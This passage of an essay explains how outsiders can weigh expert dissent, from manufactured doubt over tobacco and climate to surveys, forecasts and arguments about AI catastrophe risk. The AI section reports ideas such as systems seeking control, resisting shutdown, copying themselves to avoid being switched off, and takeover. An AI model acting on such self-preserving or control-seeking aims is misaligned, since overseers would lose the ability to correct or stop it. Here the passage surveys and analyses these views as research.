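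Short track records mostly reflect luck. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and two forecasters predict the same tosses. One puts the chance of heads at 60 per cent, the other at 40. The worse forecaster will have the better record about 32 per cent of the time after five tosses, but only about 7 per cent of the time after 51. In the main version of the model, scientists therefore start copying people who have merely been lucky, and the error spreads.

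Longer records don't remove the noise from the ranking, because by then everyone's estimates are similar. If the true figure is 70 per cent, and one scientist says 70 and another 72, it takes more than 8,000 tosses, even with perfect scoring, before the first has a 98 per cent chance of being ahead.

Huang doesn't claim that this has happened in any particular science, though psychology's rapid adoption of experiments that later failed to replicate looks somewhat similar. The result also depends on how people learn. In a model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, scientists slowly learn whom to consult by trial and error, and the most reliable end up being the ones others consult. Real scientists probably fall somewhere between the two models. In Huang's model, waiting for a longer record helped more than deliberately listening to a wider range of people, but someone facing an urgent decision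 can't wait. A layperson who asks the field's most admired scientist instead of checking records may be getting an early lucky guess that the rest of the field has copied.

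## Using the markers together

An outsider who has looked into a dissenter's funding, publications and willingness to be tested still has to weigh the findings together. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that Goldman never explained how to combine his five sources of evidence. They take his basic idea to be that a novice should prefer the expert who does better on them. That works when all the sources favor the same expert. When they conflict, the novice can multiply odds, as Goldman did when counting experts.

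### Three signs in one dissenter

Nobody has measured how much more common each sign is in manufactured doubt than in honest dissent, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a novice starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20 per cent) that a dissent is manufactured. Hidden sponsorship multiplies the odds by 6, the lack of a relevant publication record by 3, and refusal of any test by 2. For a dissenter with all three signs, the odds are

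1/4 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 9

or 9 to 1, which is 90 per cent. The sum is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary dissents:

| Dissents that remain | Manufactured | Honest | Share manufactured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Hidden sponsor (60% of manufactured, 10% of honest) | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Also no relevant record (75% and 25%) | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Also refuses any test (80% and 40%) | 72 | 8 | 90% |

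Eight honest dissents are still there at the end, all of them with every suspicious sign.

The table treats the signs as independent within each column, but they may not be. A sponsor who wants to hide its payments might recruit only people who don't publish in the field, since journals ask authors to declare their funding. If a hidden sponsor and a missing publication record always occur together, a novice who has found the first learns nothing more from the second. The odds are then 1/4 × 6 × 2, or 3 to 1, and the probability falls to 75 per cent. If the two signs overlap only partly, the missing record might multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, which gives 82 per cent.

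Some real signs overlap more than others. The symposium articles on passive smoking were worse than the journal articles regardless of who had paid for them, so a reader could learn something separate from the venue and the funder. By contrast, the heart drug researchers' long publication records were partly a product of company money, so their records and their funding were not fully separate signs.

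Signs of honest dissent also change the estimate. If the dissenter with a hidden sponsor and no record agrees to a fair test, as 20 per cent of the manufactured group and 60 per cent of the honest group would, 18 manufactured dissents and 12 honest ones remain. The probability that the dissent is manufactured drops from 82 to 60 per cent.

The starting odds matter as much as any of the signs. Odds of 1 to 4 might suit a dispute in which a large industry could lose its market. No industry had much to lose if Dan Shechtman was right about crystals, so a novice judging one of his critics might have started at 1 to 99. All three signs together would then have raised the probability to only 27 per cent.

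The result is the probability that the doubt is manufactured, not the probability that the claim is false. When a cigarette company said around 1960 that scientists had not reached agreement, the doubt was manufactured but the statement was true. A large change in the first probability can also have little effect on the second. Suppose that 80 per cent of manufactured objections to a firm consensus are wrong, as are 75 per cent of honest ones. Raising the probability that an objection is manufactured from 20 to 90 per cent would then raise the probability that it is wrong only from 76 to about 80 per cent. The novice has mainly learned to give this speaker's word little weight and to rely on other evidence.

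### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson believes that most people can do this kind of checking. Her standard in Anderson (2011), *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is someone with a high school education who can search the web, and who shouldn't have to look further than the first few results and the prominent links from them. She would have that person make three assessments of a speaker:

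- Expertise. She ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople, through science graduates and scientists in other fields, up to leaders of the field in question. The weight of their testimony rises most steeply once they regularly publish research in that field.
- Honesty. Conflicts of interest count against a speaker, as do past misconduct, cherry-picked data, quotations out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.
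- Responsibility. A trustworthy expert answers to other experts. It is a bad sign if someone avoids peer review, withholds data for no good reason, repeats refuted claims without replying to the refutation, or promotes theories that the public knows to be baseless.

The layperson then checks literature reviews, surveys of the field and statements by bodies such as national academies to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson advises suspending judgment until there is a consensus, then accepting it despite a handful of dissenters.

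Anderson's test for unanswered refutations needs no scientific knowledge. A critic of evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic repeats that there are none. Anyone can see that this isn't an answer. But Anderson accepts that if the critic had said two of the fossils were reptiles, this would have had the form of a rational reply, despite being wrong. A well-advised sponsor can always supply a reply of the right form, as the Tobacco Institute did over the smoking beagles.

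Anderson applied her criteria to climate change, starting from Wikipedia. One article there covered the Oregon Petition, which had a covering letter by Frederick Seitz and, by 2008, a claimed 31,072 signatures. *Scientific American* had sampled 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active climate researcher and six people who said they wouldn't sign again. A layperson could learn this in a few minutes. But a layperson using either Anderson's criteria or Miller's tests might well have missed what was wrong with the opioid consensus of the late 1990s.

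Anderson also admits that people who are able to check may not be inclined to. She cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed authors on climate change. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was a trustworthy expert, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent.

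### Does checking experts take expertise?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Levy argues that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's can't do what they are meant to do. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field judges a question in another. Such judgments are usually unreliable, despite the expert's scientific training. Levy thinks a novice who chooses between two experts in a long-running dispute is doing much the same thing with less training.

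He goes through the criteria one at a time. A consensus is good evidence only if its members are suitably independent, but all scientists rely on one another, and judging how much reliance is normal in a field such as glaciology takes inside knowledge. Interests are hard to compare because many mainstream scientists depend on grants and want prestige. Track records are little help when experts dispute what counts as success. For example, researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but other research finds that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. A novice can hardly judge specialists' forecasts when the specialists can't agree on what happened.

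In Levy's view, people do use the criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust the experts those universities employ, and someone who trusts a rival set of institutions will reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. Levy thinks climate sceptics typically do look at credentials, but they started by trusting the wrong sources, so checking more carefully wouldn't help. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo lend this some support. They report that psychologists have no systematic account of how novices choose experts, but that people in general already judge messages by cues much like Goldman's, such as the source's past performance, incentives and agreement with the majority.

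Levy's own concessions suggest the best reply. He allows that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than producing one, because the novice can build on whatever both sides accept, and that reminders to check an expert's funding are sometimes useful. He denies that the criteria can justify trust from scratch, but the markers only have to be somewhat more common on one side than on the other. A novice who accepts Levy's point can use smaller multipliers. If we halve all three in the worked example, to 3, 1.5 and 1, the probability comes to 53 per cent instead of 90, still well above the initial 20 per cent.

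Some checks also don't depend on which institutions a person trusts. Rob Honeycutt and Pierre Gosselin disagreed about the climate, but they agreed in advance on the satellite records that would decide their bet. Anyone could see from old newspapers that the cigarette companies had changed the proof they wanted, without trusting the American Cancer Society. Levy objects that if track records were useful in a persistent dispute, people would have used them already, but some of the best evidence arrives late, as the tobacco documents did. His objection is strongest when a novice has to judge how independent a consensus is, and weakest when both sides admit a payment. It remains unanswered for someone who distrusts every source that could report the payment.

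### Warning people about the tactics

Psychologists have tested whether a short lesson can make people better at telling genuine dissent from manufactured doubt. They call the lesson an inoculation because it shows people a weakened form of a misleading argument, along with a warning and a refutation, before they meet the full version.

John Cook and two colleagues used the tobacco industry as the lesson in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, which reports two experiments on Americans. In the first, 714 people were divided among five groups. Four groups read a mock news article that gave mainstream climate scientists and contrarians equal space, and some of them had first read how the tobacco industry staged a fake debate. In the second, with 392 people, the misleading text came from the Oregon Petition. The warning featured an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians vouched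 for a brand of cigarette, and it didn't mention the petition. Afterwards participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97. These were the average estimates:

| What participants read | Balanced article | Petition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 68.9% | 54.5% |
| Misleading text only | 63.5% | 44.5% |
| Tobacco warning, then misleading text | 70.0% | 51.6% |
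| Tobacco warning only | – | 50.4% |
| The 97% figure, then misleading text | 86.1% | – |

The warning roughly cancelled the effect of the balanced article, but telling people the 97 per cent figure did far more. In the petition experiment, the average differences weren't statistically significant. The clearer result was that the petition mainly swayed people who strongly favoured free markets, and that the warning protected them.

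Later studies have been less encouraging. Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2022), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, repeated the petition experiment in German with 629 people and found that neither the petition nor the warning had much effect. Their participants were unusually well educated and already accepted climate change, so the petition was unlikely to sway them even without a warning.

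In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger sample of 3,007 Americans, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Half read the tobacco warning, extended to cover genetically modified food, and half read about an airline. Everyone then chose among headlines, some citing real experts and some citing people such as a farmer or "science majors". The warning raised the share who chose a reliable headline from 63.6 to 73.4 per cent on climate and from 57.3 to 61.3 per cent on modified food. But participants then read a whole misleading article, which made their beliefs less accurate, and the warning didn't measurably reduce this effect.

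Almost all the improvement in headline choice came from people avoiding bad headlines. The warning did little to make good ones more attractive, and it made people slightly less likely to believe a true headline in which 90 Nobel laureates called modified food safe. The drop was only 0.05 on a four-point scale. The warning about dishonest experts may have reduced trust in honest ones. But the laureates had won their prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine, so a reader who remembered Seitz had some reason to ask how many of them had studied crops.

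Experiments with other warnings have also had mixed results. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, with 2,167 participants, found that stating the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of it by about 20 percentage points. Misinformation erased that gain, but a warning about politically motivated misinformation helped to preserve it. A replication with 792 people, *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change*, found the warning no better than the consensus figure alone, but *Combatting climate change misinformation* reproduced the original effects when the misinformation came a week later. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test, in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. They tried six messages, including one on scientific consensus and one on why scientists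 deserve trust, on 6,816 people, then showed them 20 real tweets attacking climate science or policy. The messages gave almost no protection.

Warnings may be better at teaching people to recognise a tactic than at protecting their beliefs. This also seems to hold when the tactic is to exaggerate a risk rather than cast doubt on it. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, studied 521 people and tested a warning about extreme portrayals of climate change. The warning made such posts seem considerably more manipulative, by 0.68 standard deviations.

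### Balance, disclosure and why people think experts disagree

In Cook's first experiment, reading one balanced article lowered people's estimate of the consensus by about five points and had no significant effect on their other views about climate. That drop is small, but newspaper readers see many such articles. Anderson cites a study in which nearly 60 per cent of climate articles in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether warming was happening or what caused it, compared with 9 per cent in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland.

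Disclosing a sponsor makes readers more cautious about good studies as well as poor ones. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding, and 269 replied. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had, and the drop was as large for good trials as for poor ones.

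Disclosure can also backfire. In a study published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A scientist who discloses funding may similarly feel free to argue harder, so a reader should probably discount the scientist's claims more than feels natural.

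Laypeople may also misread why experts disagree. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) compared the views of climate scientists, climate policy experts and astrophysicists with those of university students and graduates. The students and graduates were more inclined than the climate experts to attribute disagreement among climate scientists to different assumptions, data or preferred methods. These are legitimate reasons to disagree, and someone who expects them can easily mistake a manufactured dispute for an honest one. Everyone surveyed had attended university, so the general public may see it differently.

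### Two ways to be wrong

An outsider can dismiss an honest dissenter or trust a paid one. No criterion is reliable enough to rule out both errors, as de Melo-Martín and Intemann have argued, so the outsider has to decide which is worse. Let D be the cost of dismissing an honest dissenter, T the average cost of trusting manufactured doubt, and p the chance that the doubt is manufactured. As with a bet, dismissal makes sense when

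p × T > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + T)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for discounting a dissenting claim is a 50 per cent chance that the doubt is manufactured. For a smoker in 1960, wrongly trusting the companies' scientists could mean an early death, while wrongly ignoring an honest sceptic meant giving up cigarettes unnecessarily. If the first error was nine times as bad, the threshold was 10 per cent. The starting odds of 1 to 4 are a 20 per cent chance, so the smoker could have discounted the reassurance before checking anyone's funding.

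A journal editor can take more risk with a sponsored paper, because referees will examine it anyway. If rejecting an honest paper unread is four times as bad as sending a sponsored one out for review, rejection is justified only when the probability of sponsorship is above 80 per cent. For a dissenter with all three signs, that probability would be 90 per cent if the signs were independent, but only 75 per cent if the funding and publication-record signs always came together. The editor's decision therefore depends on how much those two signs overlap, which is easy to ignore when all three are present.

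Journalists have a harder choice because their mistakes reach all their readers. Drawing on experience as a science reporter, Time (2025) writes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that journalists often can't assess what their expert sources tell them. But they seldom have to choose between saying nothing and giving both sides equal time. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes two other options for a public discussion: inviting more defenders of the consensus than deniers, and warning the audience about false balance beforehand.

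When the dissenter is the one giving the warning, wrongly ignoring them can do more harm than wrongly listening to them. In 2020, ignoring Lidia Morawska's group about airborne COVID-19 risked a great many infections, while listening to them mistakenly would have meant some unnecessary ventilation. A health official should therefore have needed very strong evidence of a hidden campaign before disregarding them.

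## What experts on AI risk disagree about

Someone judging a climate sceptic can look up what most climate scientists think. This is harder with AI risk, because most AI researchers agree only on the vague conclusion that the chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore. They disagree about whether it is closer to one in a thousand or one in three.

### Asking the researchers

The usual baseline is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (first released in 2024), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. One version of the survey's main question was how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered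 this version, and their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent.

The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Ten researchers who answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78 per cent would have the same median and mean as the survey. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so neither the people above that threshold nor those below it are a fringe.

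Many respondents also can't be classed simply as optimists or pessimists. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

Worried researchers may be more likely to answer such a survey. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that participants were paid, and that about 95 per cent of those who started reached the end. Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 per cent. So people with a special interest in the subject didn't create that figure, though nobody knows what the 85 per cent of those contacted who didn't respond would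 have said. Selection can matter. People who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent when they answered a nearly identical question beforehand.

The answers also depend on wording. Respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about nearly the same event, every occupation becoming automatable, they gave even odds by 2116. Answers to the extinction questions varied less, with a median of 5 or 10 per cent for every version, though little can be inferred from the difference between 5 and 10.

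Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a different complaint, from critics who think speculation about the distant future distracts people from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of more than 4,000 researchers. The team asked them, "What worries you most about AI?", an open question that did not prompt them to think of extinction (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). About 3 per cent mentioned existential risk. On a separate question, 54 per cent said AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent said the two were about equal, and 9 per cent said the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025).

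The website Intelligibberish reported the 3 per cent under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), but the figure doesn't support that claim. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may well be more worried about misinformation, which is happening now. The survey is good evidence of what comes to researchers' minds first, and its findings and the probabilities reported by Grace and colleagues can both be accurate. The survey's response rate was only 4 per cent, as AI Impacts, a rival pollster, points out.

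### What counts as a catastrophe

The newest probabilities come from a standing panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists answered questions in May and June 2026. A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years. These were the median answers:

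| If AI progress up to 2030 is | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two panellists could agree with every figure in the table and still disagree about the overall danger if they differ on how likely rapid progress is. If these were the only two scenarios, a panellist who gave rapid progress a 90 per cent chance should put the overall risk by 2100 at 9.2 per cent, and one who gave it a 10 per cent chance should put it at 2.8 per cent.

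Medians can also make a panel look more united than it is. When the institute launched this panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 survey, which would also count a world in which AI permanently took control but killed few people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports three rounds of questions to 272 experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 out of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. Those chances can't be compared directly with 0.08 or 1 per cent either, because the threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. A loss of more than $100 billion or a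 million deaths was enough, whereas the forecasting panel's definition requires over 800 million deaths.

Some surveys ask people what should be done about AI risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. We can't infer from this how likely the respondents think catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent might find that intolerable and favour a pause, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent might oppose one because rivals would carry on.

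The best-known people on both sides are outliers in their probability estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the oldest research institute on AI risk, at more than 95 per cent, and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, at less than 0.01 per cent. Both are dissenters if the 2023 median is the majority view.

### The warners

In 2023, hundreds of experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed, for somewhat different reasons.

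In 2023, Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, stopped believing that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He argues that digital systems can pass on what they learn by copying it, which people can't, and that a capable system will seek more control because control helps with almost any task. He also says there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He puts the danger at 10 to 20 per cent.

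Bengio also became alarmed in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate from that year of a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". He worries most about agents, which pursue goals on their own, and he has since worked on a design that would answer questions without having goals. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that this work had made him much more optimistic. Experts who warn of a risk can become more hopeful about solving it while still believing it is real.

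Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, blames the risk on giving machines fixed objectives. People seldom manage to specify everything they care about, and a machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop anyone switching it off. He thinks machines designed to be uncertain about what people want would be much safer. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argued that companies train their systems instead of designing them, so nobody can choose what goals the systems will end up with, and that humanity won't get a second try if the first superhuman system goes wrong.

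Lists of such estimates mix answers to different questions. The list that gives these figures for Hinton and Yudkowsky also gives 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher. Christiano published that number in 2023 as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent.

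Christiano, now at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since become more worried about the near future. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The Jerusalem Post, in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more the same month.

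A milder warning drew much wider support within the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They agreed that there is a "real risk" of AI advancing beyond human control, but people who put that risk at 2 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign the statement.

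### The sceptics

The leading sceptics have less in common with each other than the warners do. LeCun expects machines to become smarter than people eventually, but he thinks today's language models won't get there. In a 2024 interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he argued that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that countermeasures will keep up with it. For example, he said people will have AI assistants that block persuasive attacks by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expected breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody would gain a lasting advantage.

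Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, thinks the danger is too remote and vague to act on. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2023 he said he still couldn't see how AI would cause human extinction.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may be as important as electricity, but they expect businesses and governments to take decades to adopt it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They had earlier argued that estimates of extinction risk, whether 5 per cent or 0.01 per cent, are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from.

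Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects more of the argument made by those who warn of extinction. In a much-cited 2021 paper, she and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. She regards talk of extinction as advertising, because it makes the products sound powerful and draws attention away from the people they already harm.

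Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is often grouped with the sceptics because he has spent years arguing that language models are unreliable and that making them bigger won't produce general intelligence. Yet he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he asked the US Senate for strict regulation. In 2025 he wrote that his estimate of the risk of extinction, although still low, had gone up. He fits partly with the warners, who think AI risk is serious, and partly with the sceptics, who think it is small or remote.

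An outsider who counted these people as five or six votes against AI risk would learn less than the number suggests, because their reasons conflict. Bender thinks the systems don't understand anything, while LeCun thinks later ones will understand a great deal and remain controllable. A very capable AI would count against Bender's argument but leave most of LeCun's intact. But because they reach similar conclusions for such different reasons, they probably aren't just echoing each other, which was Goldman's worry about head counts.

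Those among these people who have changed their minds have mostly become more concerned. Hinton and Bengio moved furthest, in 2023, and Christiano and Marcus have moved since. LeCun has not joined them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) still places LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever on a range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

### Publication records on both sides

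Anderegg's publication counts sharply separated the two sides of the climate dispute, but nothing similar separates the two camps in AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same body of work on neural networks. Bengio is, by some counts, the most cited living scientist, but LeCun and Ng are also among the most cited researchers in the field. An outsider who went by citations would have to take both sides seriously.

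Publication record does separate some individuals. Yudkowsky is self-taught and has published little in peer-reviewed journals, so a cutoff like Anderegg's would exclude him, the most pessimistic of the well-known people warning about AI risk, and keep LeCun. That is a reason to look for his arguments in the work of people with stronger records, such as Russell, who makes several of them.

No established field covers the whole question. Expertise in training neural networks is relevant to whether AI systems will acquire unwanted goals, but much less relevant to how fast companies will adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the speed of adoption the most weight, and economists and historians of technology might know more about it. Grace and colleagues warn that their survey respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general skill at forecasting. A long list of AI papers is therefore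 better evidence that someone understands the technology than that they can predict its effects on the world.

### Eight weeks of argument

People sometimes disagree only because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The study, published in 2024, had 22 participants with opposing views. The concerned participants were all specialists in AI or catastrophic risk, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

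The concerned group and the sceptics read, debated and made forecasts for about eight weeks, but neither moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

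The two groups mostly agreed about the next few years but disagreed about what would happen later and how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity is hard to wipe out. The concerned group thought this history would be a poor guide once something more intelligent than people arrived. Disagreement about the speed of AI progress might alone explain a threefold gap, like the one between the two imaginary panellists, but it can't easily explain a 170-fold gap.

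The sceptics and the concerned group gave closer estimates when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a major fall in population or in people's well-being. The sceptics put the probability at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things might go wrong.

The study was small, and almost all the superforecasters were on one side, so it can't separate the effect of expertise in AI from the effect of being a habitual forecaster. But it rules out the simplest explanation, that the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't talked to each other.

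### Unfamiliar ideas

Ignorance may still explain some disagreement in the wider field. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal will have reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. This idea is basic to the case made by those who warn of catastrophe. Respondents who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least worried. Field also found that the experts fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control.

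Field's survey doesn't establish that sceptics doubt the risk because they haven't done the reading, though warners could take it that way. People who are already worried are more likely to do the reading, and those who find the premise silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which also counts against ignorance as a simple explanation. The best-known sceptics have certainly heard the arguments, and LeCun has been debating them in public for years.

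Field and two colleagues later interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and would gradually take over AI development itself, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

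Even policy specialists split this way. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 experts whether a few groups would still control the most advanced AI in 2035. Forty-six per cent said they would, 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of countries and other groups, and hardly anyone took a position in between. The council attributes the split to two incompatible beliefs, one that progress will keep requiring enormous computing power and the other that a breakthrough will make progress cheap.

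### Where the arguments part

To find the sources of disagreement, Koçak and colleagues used several language models to analyze arguments that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast in episodes up to March 2026. The models split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, in over 9,000 pairs, and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled.

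| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The few remaining disagreements were about definitions. Guests talked mostly about facts but seldom disagreed over them. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of disaster at 99.9 per cent, agree about what current systems can do, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more while the system kept modifying itself. LeCun's reply depends on failures arriving slowly enough for people to correct them, whereas Yampolskiy thinks the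 first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it.

The method has weaknesses. One interviewer chose the guests, and people who like long podcasts may hold stronger opinions than the typical researcher. Language models sorted the arguments, although two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments raised no concerns about 196. The result is more credible because the adversarial collaboration, which used a different method, also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes.

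Experts on AI risk disagree about a cause, which should encourage anyone who hopes that evidence will eventually settle the matter. But this doesn't show that the disagreement is honest, because the cigarette companies also argued about a cause.

### A real disagreement that campaigns can use

All this would be hard to explain as the work of a sponsor. Thousands of researchers gave answers spread across almost the whole range in a survey that didn't attach names to answers. The sceptical forecasters kept their opinion through eight weeks of argument. Leading sceptics contradict one another on basic points, which the organisers of a coordinated campaign would try to avoid. An outsider can be fairly confident that experts really disagree about AI risk, whoever employs or funds them.

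That confidence applies to the dispute as a whole, not necessarily to each person in it. Koçak and colleagues point out that they studied what guests said, which may differ from what the guests believe. A company spokesman could repeat LeCun's argument word for word without believing it.

A campaign can mislead by selecting from honest opinions. Hill & Knowlton looked for existing sceptics among scientists, and a wide range of opinion gives a sponsor more to choose from. A company fighting regulation could tell legislators that only 3 per cent of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry, and that experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if progress is slow. A group campaigning for a ban could tell them that up to half of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction, and that experts give each of 18 kinds of AI risk a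 better than one in ten chance of turning catastrophic by 2030. All four figures come from real surveys, but a legislator who heard from only one side could not tell what had been left out.

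## Money and interests in the dispute over AI risk

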